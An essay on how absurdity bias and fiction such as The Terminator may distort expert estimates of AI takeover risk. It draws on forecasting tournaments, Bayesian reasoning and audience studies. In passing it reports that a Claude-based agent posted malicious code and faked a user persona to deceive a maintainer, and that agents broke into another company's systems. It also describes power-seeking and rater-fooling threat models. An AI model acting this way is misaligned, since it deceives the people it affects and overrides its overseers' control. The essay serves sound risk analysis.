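# Detecting absurdity bias and fiction anchoring in expert assessments of AI risk

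## How experts are asked about AI risk

Absurdity bias and fiction anchoring can both distort an expert's estimate of the danger from advanced artificial intelligence. Absurdity bias means rejecting a scenario because it sounds strange, in a case where strangeness is a poor guide to truth. Fiction anchoring means using a film or novel as the starting point or point of comparison for a judgement, in a way that distorts the result. Either error can push an estimate up or down. Someone who has watched a lot of robot films may dismiss the whole subject as fiction, or may think a machine uprising is likely because it is easy to picture.

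Expert estimates matter because there is little other evidence, and no list of past AI catastrophes to count. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI nevertheless names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that need assessment. People who want a probability mostly ask experts for one.

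### The risk argument

These experts are judging the argument that AI systems may become more capable than people and may pursue goals nobody intended, and that if both happen, people may be unable to stop them.

Engineers do not write goals into a modern AI system line by line. Newcomers tend to find the step about goals odd because they assume that the engineers who build a system choose what it does. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the system's answers, and training strengthens whatever earned high ratings. A system trained this way might learn to help people, or it might learn to get high ratings, and these goals differ whenever a rater can be fooled. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a Toronto lecture that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*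 for Forbes Australia. Researchers call a system misaligned if it pursues objectives other than the intended ones.

Such a system would be hard to stop because, as Uuk and colleagues explain, a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference. They call this power-seeking, though the term doesn't imply a human lust for power. Similarly, someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to build a casino both need money, and both need to stay alive until the building is finished.

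Experts disagree about how much of this has already shown up in practice. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, told the Toronto audience about an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public site to complete a task. It then created a second persona, posing as a user, to persuade the human maintainer that the code was reasonable. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, attributes such incidents to bad engineering. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

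The research literature does not settle the matter either. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The label describes the direction and quality of the evidence, and they state explicitly that it is not an estimate of probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which are much less capable than those of late 2026.

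### Who counts as an expert

Machine-learning researchers are the obvious people to ask about AI risk, since they build the technology. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, but cautioned that these researchers are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Safety researchers study how AI systems might go wrong and know the argument for AI risk best. Many of them chose the field because that argument worried them, so their average estimate is weak evidence of what informed people in general think. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. They know how to estimate the probability of uncertain events, but may know little about AI.

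None of these groups has a track record of estimating AI risk. An engineer can check an estimated pump failure rate against data from thousands of pumps, but no AI takeover has happened against which to check a forecast. If one did happen, there might be no survivors to evaluate the forecasts.

The nearest substitute is to check how the same people did on questions that have since been resolved. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute reported that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters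 and experts had been almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups had failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so it is little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

### How far apart the answers lie

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5% and the highest 95%. Nine people said 70% or more.

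Most of the respondents had already decided that the danger was worth devoting their careers to, as the organisers acknowledged. Critics added that the people invited to respond leaned towards one cluster of opinion within the field. The respondents also interpreted the question differently, so two people who both answered 25% might have held quite different beliefs. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment, so long as considered human preferences still had a major influence on it.

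Christiano's view in November 2026 was starker. He told the Toronto audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Field reported. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans now do, and that people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reported that "high" meant "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, and less if governments step in. A week later Christiano said on a podcast that the risk for the next year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months before, and stressed that he spoke for himself.

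At the other end, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote of "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). Marcus grants that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but he disputes the step from there to everyone's death, which he thinks nobody has worked out properly. The median expert on a standing panel falls between these extremes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives that expert's probability of an AI catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 as 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

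Some of this spread comes from differences in the questions, which cover different outcomes and periods. A takeover need not kill everyone, and a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity need not end human control. Some questions cover the next three years, while others cover the rest of the century. But clearer definitions would not resolve the disagreement between Christiano and LeCun.

An expert's stated probability may also differ from his or her credence, the degree of belief the expert actually holds. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, alleged in September 2026 that senior people at AI companies soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Marcus quotes the allegation and a reply from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

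### A vocabulary for errors of judgement

Psychologists use the terms "heuristic" and "bias" to describe how judgements like these can go wrong. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives quick and usually decent answers. For example, a traveller in a strange town who picks the crowded restaurant over the empty one will mostly eat well. A bias is a systematic error, meaning one that repeatedly leans the same way. Heuristics produce biases when people apply them in the wrong situations. The same traveller will keep choosing bad restaurants near coach stops, because crowds go there for the parking rather than the food.

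Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to its starting point. A buyer will often offer more for a house listed at £400,000 than for the same house listed at £340,000. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording alone. For example, shoppers prefer yoghurt labelled "95% fat-free" to the same yoghurt labelled "5% fat".

Representativeness is the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture. People told about a quiet man who loves books and wears cardigans guess that he is a librarian, although far more men work in shops. The habit can override logic. Yudkowsky (2006) retells the best-known demonstration, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. They told 88 undergraduates about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice,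 and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". This ranking cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, so it can't be done with a single forecast of a single catastrophe.

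### Showing a bias without knowing the true risk

Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 0.1% and another puts it at 60%. At least one of them has misjudged the evidence, but we can't tell which from the numbers alone. Attributing the low figure to absurdity bias, or the high one to films, already assumes a view of how large the risk is. Waiting until 2100 would not fully settle the question, because even if no takeover happened, the second expert had given that outcome a 40% chance.

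A faulty bathroom scale is easier to detect than faulty judgement. Its owner may not know his own weight, but he should distrust the scale if its reading changes with the colour of his shirt, if it shows a packed suitcase as lighter than the clothes inside it, or if it has been wrong about every known weight he has tried. Each of these checks has a counterpart for human judgement.

Judgments that change in response to irrelevant information show bias, even if the correct answer is unknown. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city had been negligent in not hiring a watcher for a drawbridge that could cause a flood. The city counted as negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. One group learned only what the city had known at the time, and 76% of them thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Another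 group also learned that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent, although the later flood had no bearing on what the city could have foreseen. The experimenters also warned a third group against hindsight, but 56% of them still found the city negligent. Grace and colleagues applied the same logic to AI when they gave random groups of researchers different wordings of a question.

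This reasoning holds only if the detail is irrelevant, and that requires an argument. If the jurors had been asked to estimate how flood-prone the bridge was, news of a flood would have been good evidence.

The rules of probability are enough to detect inconsistency in forecasts. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a separate group about a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. Yudkowsky reports that the second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely. The added detail made a better story, which made the forecast more convincing. The result doesn't show whether the first group's estimates were too low or the second group's were too high.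 Because the groups were made up of different people, it also doesn't show that any individual analyst was inconsistent.

The same check also works on one person's estimates, and can show that they are consistent. Christiano's figures fit together once their conditions are taken into account, though that doesn't make them correct. They look inconsistent because a steady 10% risk each year adds up to only about 27% over three years, and reaching 50% in that time would take about 21% a year. But he gave the 50% figure for development at full speed, said that much of the risk lay beyond the first year, and, as Constantin reports, put the one-year risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions.

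Errors can be measured only on questions with known answers, so evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophe has to come from related questions. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky cites, people judged that accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. Later work found that such errors closely tracked newspaper coverage. Some AI forecasts can also be checked. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level by the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute found that across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

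Four results from one fast-moving field are weak evidence that superforecasters find rapid AI progress absurd and that this explains their low estimates of catastrophe. Whatever made one forecast too low probably affected the others. In the same tournament, the median domain expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual figure was $7.50. Experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

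## When "that sounds absurd" is evidence and when it is not

People who reject strange claims are usually right. For example, nobody needs to investigate a neighbour's story that his dead grandfather came to dinner. The absurdity heuristic is the rule of thumb that a claim is probably false if it violates our sense of what is typical. Absurdity bias is the error of applying this rule where it doesn't hold.

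Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, explained both ideas in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007). He described the heuristic as the opposite of representativeness, the habit behind the Linda result, because it makes a claim seem improbable when it clashes with people's mental picture. His examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking, which is the only one that has come to seem less absurd since 2007.

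Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly to an absurd claim when a plan depends on it. People shrug at a man who says he saw a little blue man in the street, but they respond more harshly if he wants their wallet and promises that a little blue man will bring them a pot of gold. Yudkowsky had no experiment to support this, but he thought it might explain why people object so fiercely to forecasts about technology.

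### Where the heuristic fails

Yudkowsky named three circumstances in which the absurdity heuristic becomes a bias. The first is when a person knows the underlying laws. A rising object seems absurd because most things fall when you let go of them, but anyone who can calculate the lift on a helium balloon should trust the calculation. The second is when a person has other abstract evidence, such as statistics. Yudkowsky's example was research finding that extra medical spending has no net effect on health. Someone may have good reasons to doubt that research, but "medicine obviously cures people" isn't one of them. The third is when surface appearances change too much for the heuristic to work at all, which Yudkowsky thought was true of the future over intervals of about fifty years.

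These rules help someone who already has good evidence against a first impression, but not someone deciding whether to look for it. The blogger Scott Alexander ran into this problem after mocking Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. A reader worried that Alexander was judging the plan by how absurd it sounded, when he believes things that many people find absurd, including that AI is dangerous.

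Alexander replied in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that every argument relies at some point on judging something absurd. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, that would rule out the project only if Saudi builders couldn't work ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check their past projects, but he would then be assuming that Saudi Arabia has no secret construction technology. Investigators have to stop checking at some point, and they stop when the remaining possibilities seem too silly to check.

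Alexander admits he has no great answer for where to stop. He suggests keeping score, because people who find that events they gave a 1% chance happen a third of the time are dismissing claims too early. He also recommends looking again when someone trustworthy asks, and occasionally investigating something that feels certain. Experts can keep score on forecasts of AI progress but not of AI catastrophe.

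### How much the feeling is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a more exact answer. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule for strangeness is:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(sounds absurd | true) / P(sounds absurd | false)

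The vertical bar means "given that". The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which true claims sound absurd divided by the rate at which false ones do. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the feeling of absurdity is not evidence either way. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more the feeling counts against the claim.

How much an absurd-sounding claim should be doubted depends on its subject. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that among everyday claims that people bother to doubt, 1% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones sound absurd. Sounding absurd then multiplies the odds that such a claim is true by 1/90. If the figures for claims about distant technology are 60% and 90%, it multiplies the odds by only 2/3.

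| Probability before | After, for an everyday claim | After, for distant technology |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.67% |

The feeling that a claim is absurd is strong evidence against an everyday claim but very weak evidence against one about distant technology. Still, if a claim about distant technology had a 1% probability before we considered that feeling, it remains very unlikely afterwards. A low estimate of AI risk therefore doesn't prove absurdity bias, because the expert may have had good reasons to start with a low probability.

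Experts can also disagree about which column a claim belongs in. Yudkowsky's argument about unstable surfaces was about periods of fifty years, so it is a better reason to put a forecast about 2100 in the right-hand column than to put Christiano's warning about the next three years there. Anyone who puts the warning there has to argue that AI is changing as much in three years as most technologies do in fifty.

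An expert can easily count strangeness twice, by starting at 1% because a takeover sounds strange and then lowering the figure again for the same reason. Strangeness also becomes weaker evidence once the expert has worked through the argument. Someone who has calculated the lift on a balloon and checked the result will probably still find a rising object odd, whether or not the calculation is right, so the oddness is no longer much reason to doubt the calculation.

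### Strange predictions that came true

The 60% in the example represents the historical claim that accurate descriptions of the future have often sounded absurd in advance. Yudkowsky cites the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was charged with fraud in 1913 for selling shares on the promise that the human voice would soon be transmitted across the Atlantic. His accusers called the promise "absurd and deliberately misleading". People were making transatlantic calls by radio before the end of the 1920s.

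Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power is a more famous case, but a weaker one than it looks. In September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". Five years later Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence that uranium atoms split, and by 1951 a reactor was generating electricity (MacGregor, 2011, *Ernest Rutherford*).

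But Rutherford had given a reason. When protons were fired at atoms, a single collision could release more energy than the proton had carried, but on average the method used more energy than it produced. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, compares the method to fueling an engine with antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. MacGregor agrees that Rutherford was right about single reactions. A chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others, made atomic power possible.

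Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, was to infer "no method will work" from "this method wastes energy". Newspapers made that inference look better supported than it was. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) told readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved hopes of getting energy from atoms to be moonshine, and left out his point about efficiency.

Rutherford may not have believed what he said. *Advent calendar #23* quotes the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might unlock the energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon that could follow. A commenter on the post thought scientists were too ambitious to suppress a discovery for that reason. If Jenkin is right, a favourite example of absurdity bias in an expert does not show that bias.

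### The predictions everyone forgot

Even a long list of better examples would be biased, because people remember the absurd-sounding predictions that came true and forget the ones that failed. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that the successes were "a highly self-selected sample", and another quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but "they also laughed at Bozo the Clown".

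A list of predictions that came true can help estimate only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the rate at which true claims sound absurd. It contains no false claims, so it can't help estimate the denominator, the rate at which false claims sound absurd. It also can't show how likely a strange prediction is to come true. Suppose people today make a hundred strange predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true. About five will come true, and the future will look absurd by present standards, but someone who bet against every prediction would still win about 95 bets.

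Yudkowsky went further, writing that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy". Maximum entropy means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, which for a yes-or-no question is 50% each. One of his readers pointed out how much overconfidence can hurt a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of ten "absurd" claims, and one comes true. The forecaster has given that set of results a probability of about 0.9%. Giving each claim 10% would have raised that to 3.9%, about four times as high, while giving each claim 50% would have lowered it to only 0.1%.

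So the forecaster who says 1% is overconfident, but still does much better than one who knows nothing. Yudkowsky's claim holds only if "absurd" means a probability below about 0.1%, or if absurd claims come true more often than in this example. A forecaster who says 1% does no better than one who knows nothing once about 15% of the claims come true.

To find out how often absurd-sounding predictions come true, we need a collection of predictions that weren't chosen because they succeeded. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened, and judged that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change. This is some evidence against generally preferring unsurprising forecasts. But a prediction of change need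 not sound absurd, and people may have kept their most absurd ideas to themselves.

Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than they predicted the technology itself. An AI catastrophe and a future in which AI turns out to be harmless would both be effects of technology, so this finding is a reason for both sides to be less confident.

Later studies found similarly mixed records. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that two forecasters had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computing and communication had. For *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (2022), Karnofsky commissioned a check on the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded that they "weren't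 great, but weren't terrible either". He had picked these writers partly because their fame did not come only from having been right.

These studies measured how often predictions came true, but not how absurd each one sounded at the time. Estimating the likelihood ratio requires both. Absurdity ratings collected today would be unreliable, because people now know how the predictions turned out.

### Checks an expert can make alone

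An expert who finds AI takeover absurd can start by asking which premise is false. Marcus can answer this, since he rejects the step from superintelligence to everyone's death. Someone can also doubt a conclusion without thinking any one premise false, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that AI systems will become more capable than people, a 50% chance that they will then pursue goals nobody intended, and a 50% chance that people will then be unable to stop them. The chance of all three is 12.5%. To reach 0.1%, the expert would need to give each step about a 10% chance. If no step seems that unlikely on its own, the 0.1% estimate may come from how the whole story sounds.

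Alexander's regress applies here too, since the expert may reject a premise only because it sounds absurd. Still, a narrow premise is easier to check than a whole catastrophe scenario.

Another check is to restate the conclusion in dull words. "The machines rise up" might become "companies come to depend on software whose aims they cannot verify, and fail to regain control of it". If an expert means the same thing by both but finds the second much more likely, the dramatic wording was affecting the estimate. The restatement has to keep everything that matters. Neom sounds reasonable as "a high-density linear development" because that phrase leaves out how long it is. A worried expert can also restate a vivid disaster story this way and see how much of the worry remains.

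In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a check that needs only arithmetic. He had noticed people becoming much more worried whenever a company released a better AI system, even if they had expected better systems. A consistent person's credence today equals the probability-weighted average of the credences they might hold later. Anyone who expects their later credence to be higher on average should raise it now.

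Suppose an expert says 1% now but thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing evidence that would move her to 10%. Even if her credence fell to zero in every other case, her average future credence would be 60% of 10%, or 6%, so she is already committed to at least 6%. To stay at 1%, she can give herself at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. Carlsmith's general rule is that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance of their credence growing x-fold.

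The rule also applies to people who are waiting for a signal. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who will keep their estimate below one in a thousand until the argument has conventional academic backing, such as a paper in *Nature*. If there is a 10% chance of such a paper and it would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1%, that estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

Carlsmith caught himself making this mistake. He had published a 5% estimate of AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrived. When he imagined facing it, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He thinks the danger had felt unreal from a distance. When he first heard of AI risk, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was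 like the film *I, Robot*.

A predictable change of mind is not always a mistake. Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Katja Grace, of passengers in a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so their chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. The passengers have an 80% chance of passing that point without seeing a sign, which should raise their estimate to 10%. A sceptic about AI risk may likewise expect to grow a little more worried as advanced AI gets closer, but a jump from 8% to 50% would need further explanation.

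The fear people expect to feel later can also be a poor guide. People with a phobia of flying know they will think a crash more likely once they board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. The check works only for changes of mind that the expert would regard as a sound response to evidence. It also works badly for very small probabilities. Carlsmith imagines someone who demands to know the chance that the next president will be a potato, gets a made-up answer, and then objects when the answer changes. He also says that if an old estimate was too low, the right response is to say "oops" and correct it, rather than keep the new one low for consistency.

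The same arithmetic applies to the most worried experts. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%. The arithmetic also limits how often anyone should expect their estimate to swing back and forth. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent person would see less than a 0.5% chance of their estimate going from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Carlsmith reports that many people's worry, including his own, does swing from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates depend on which part they are thinking about.

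### Accepting a claim because it is strange

People who have learned to distrust the feeling of absurdity can make the opposite error of accepting a claim because absurd-sounding claims have sometimes been true. In the example with distant technology, sounding absurd still lowered a claim's odds by a third. If true and false claims sounded absurd equally often, sounding absurd would not change the odds. It would raise them only if true claims sounded absurd more often than false ones, and no list of visionaries who were proved right can show that. A worried expert who answers every critic with the story of Rutherford may rebut a bad objection, but has given no reason to expect an AI takeover.

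Yudkowsky himself warned that even in an absurd future, some things cannot happen. As far as he knew, nothing that happened in the twentieth century broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already knew in 1850. A reader replied that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. Even so, there is far stronger evidence against a claim that conflicts with a well-tested law than against one that merely sounds odd.

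Alexander also suggests asking why a claim came to your attention. If you arbitrarily pick the number 282,058 and wonder whether a random draw from a million will match it, you can dismiss the idea at once, because you had no reason to choose that number. Neom deserves more thought, because the Saudi government was prepared to spend $500 billion on it. Alexander still dismisses it, arguing that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to disagree with him.

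The risk argument also deserves more thought than an arbitrary number, since Hinton and Christiano both take it seriously. Their concern is weaker evidence the more likely they would be to feel it even if the argument were wrong. Sceptics can point out that safety researchers often chose their field because they were already worried, and worried experts can reply that people who build AI for a living have an incentive to think it safe. Alexander says he hates arguments like these, which explain why someone holds a belief without checking whether it is true, and he admits that his own case against Neom does the same.

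## How fiction can shift an expert's judgement

When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, he asked whether it was like a film. Yudkowsky noticed how many news stories about AI mention *The Terminator*, in which machines at war with humanity send a robot assassin back in time. The reporters treat the film as a historical case, something that happened once and might happen again, rather than as a prophecy. Yudkowsky called this the fallacy of "generalization from fictional evidence", which means treating a story as if it were an observed case. In 2007 he described making the same mistake himself. Someone had argued that brain implants wouldn't make people much cleverer, because the most advanced character in a novel by Vernor Vinge didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he too was treating a fictional character as evidence.

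### Why stories are a poor guide

Fiction writers choose events because they are interesting. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people who get their sense of which futures are realistic from films, television and novels will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. He called this error good-story bias. Hardly any film shows humanity suddenly dying out, with no warning and no successor, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Yet Bostrom thought this might be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots. He suggested that people who suspect themselves of good-story bias should lower their credence in dramatic scenarios and raise it in dull ones, which might increase their overall estimate of the chance that humanity ends.

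The same correction can also support a sceptic's view, because a future in which AI is useful and mostly harmless would make a dull film too. Bostrom's advice helps with dividing probability among catastrophes, but it doesn't show whether the total probability of catastrophe should go up or down. He also offered it as a supposition, and described the research on how people perceive risk as "rather messy".

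Authors also have to invent details. A forecaster can admit to not knowing how an AI takeover would happen, but a screenwriter has to decide whether the machines use nuclear missiles and who leads the resistance. Each detail makes the scenario less likely. Suppose the chance of some kind of takeover is 20%, and a film adds eight details, each with a 50% chance of being right if the others are. The chance of the film's version is then about 0.08%. An expert who calls the film ridiculous is correct, but has said almost nothing about the 20%. An expert who finds the film convincing may think a takeover is more likely because of details that should have made the story harder to believe.

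### Anchoring

Fiction could distort an estimate in at least three ways: anchoring, availability and guilt by association. In the classic 1974 experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Yudkowsky recounts that paying people for accuracy made no difference.

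Even absurd anchors shift people's estimates. Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler had people consider either 1215 or 1992 before asking them when Einstein first visited the United States. These dates shifted the answers as much as the plausible dates 1905 and 1939 did. In related experiments, people usually denied that irrelevant information had influenced them when it had. An expert's assurance that films have not affected their estimate is therefore weak evidence.

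Basic anchoring has replicated well. In the Many Labs project, published in 2014, researchers asked more than 6,000 people questions such as the distance from San Francisco to New York, and people given high anchors made much higher estimates than people given low ones. But participants were told either that the distance was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000. That is real information, so some of the shift may have been reasonable. Anchoring has replicated less well when people see a number without being asked to compare it with anything. In an early experiment, people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but later attempts to reproduce effects of this kind found little or nothing.

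A film doesn't supply a percentage, and nobody asks the audience to compare one with their own, so watching it is more like seeing the restaurant's name than answering the question about the wheel. Yudkowsky asked how much larger the effect of a whole book or television show must be if a single number can do so much, but that can't be worked out from experiments on numbers. Those experiments apply better when an interviewer asks an expert, "Will it be like *The Terminator*?" and then asks for a probability, because the expert has to start from the film.

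### Availability and guilt by association

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit called the availability heuristic. More English words have R as their third letter than as their first, but most people think the opposite because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park". Someone who has seen five films about robot uprisings can easily picture an uprising, and so may think it more likely.

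Anchoring and availability usually raise an estimate of AI risk, but they can also lower it. An expert who recalls a film in which humans win may think a successful AI takeover is less likely. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has experienced it. Similarly, people who live on flood plains tend to expect nothing worse than the floods they remember.

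Guilt by association lowers an expert's estimate when a claim seems silly because it resembles a story. In 2023 the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that the AI safety community seemed to consist of people worried about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The political scientist Daniel Drezner quotes him in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. Green was reasonably asking whether the field had anything better to offer, but he jokingly attributed the second group's worry to their taste in films without saying which of their premises was false.

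Resemblance to a film counts against a claim only if false claims resemble films more often than true ones do. They may, because people who take their forecasts from films will mostly be wrong. But screenwriters have covered so many futures, from robot wars to household robots, that almost anything AI does will remind someone of a film. The resemblance also counts for less if the person making the claim can support it without mentioning the film, as Hinton and Christiano do.

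### What studies of audiences have found

Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, has wondered whether people would fear such weapons if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films, according to the Estonian defence institute ICDS (2018). The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked about weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision, sometimes calling them "killer robots", and about which science-fiction films people had seen. Half the sample got the film questions first, as a reminder, and the other half got them last.

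Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that support for a campaign against these weapons stayed the same when its name included the words "killer robots". But in the later study, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first.

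Films may not have caused the higher opposition among fans, because people who like robot stories may differ from others in many ways. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of influence, but it appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and researchers who look at several subgroups will sometimes find an effect by chance.

Other surveys have found that science-fiction fans are more enthusiastic about technology. Among 1,015 American adults who answered an online survey in February 2024, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing a way to upload human minds to computers, although series such as *Black Mirror* show people torturing uploaded minds. Viewers who felt more immersed in what they watched were also more likely to expect people to develop the technology. Expecting a technology is closer to estimating a probability than opposing a weapon is.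 But respondents answered on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and they judged whether the technology would arrive, not whether it would do harm. The survey also can't rule out that people watch science fiction because they already expect such technology.

An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people watch. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his robot helper, or a film without a humanoid robot. The students who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are, both after watching it and two weeks later. Those with a clearer idea tended to feel more connection to such robots, and those who felt more connection were more willing to buy or use one. The film was about a friendship, so the result is weak evidence about the effect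 of films in which the robot is the villain.

Appel and colleagues also cite a reason to expect weaker effects from science fiction than from other stories. David Rapp and his colleagues had people read stories containing true and false claims, then take a quiz about the real world. People relied on the stories whether the setting was ordinary or fantastical, but less when it was fantastical.

Interviews give a better idea of how people use the stories they remember. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) reports interviews with 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or engineering. The students described the best and worst futures with AI that they could imagine, and separately said what they expected to happen. Fifty of them brought up science fiction without prompting. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight said that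 science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of the eight referred to it anyway.

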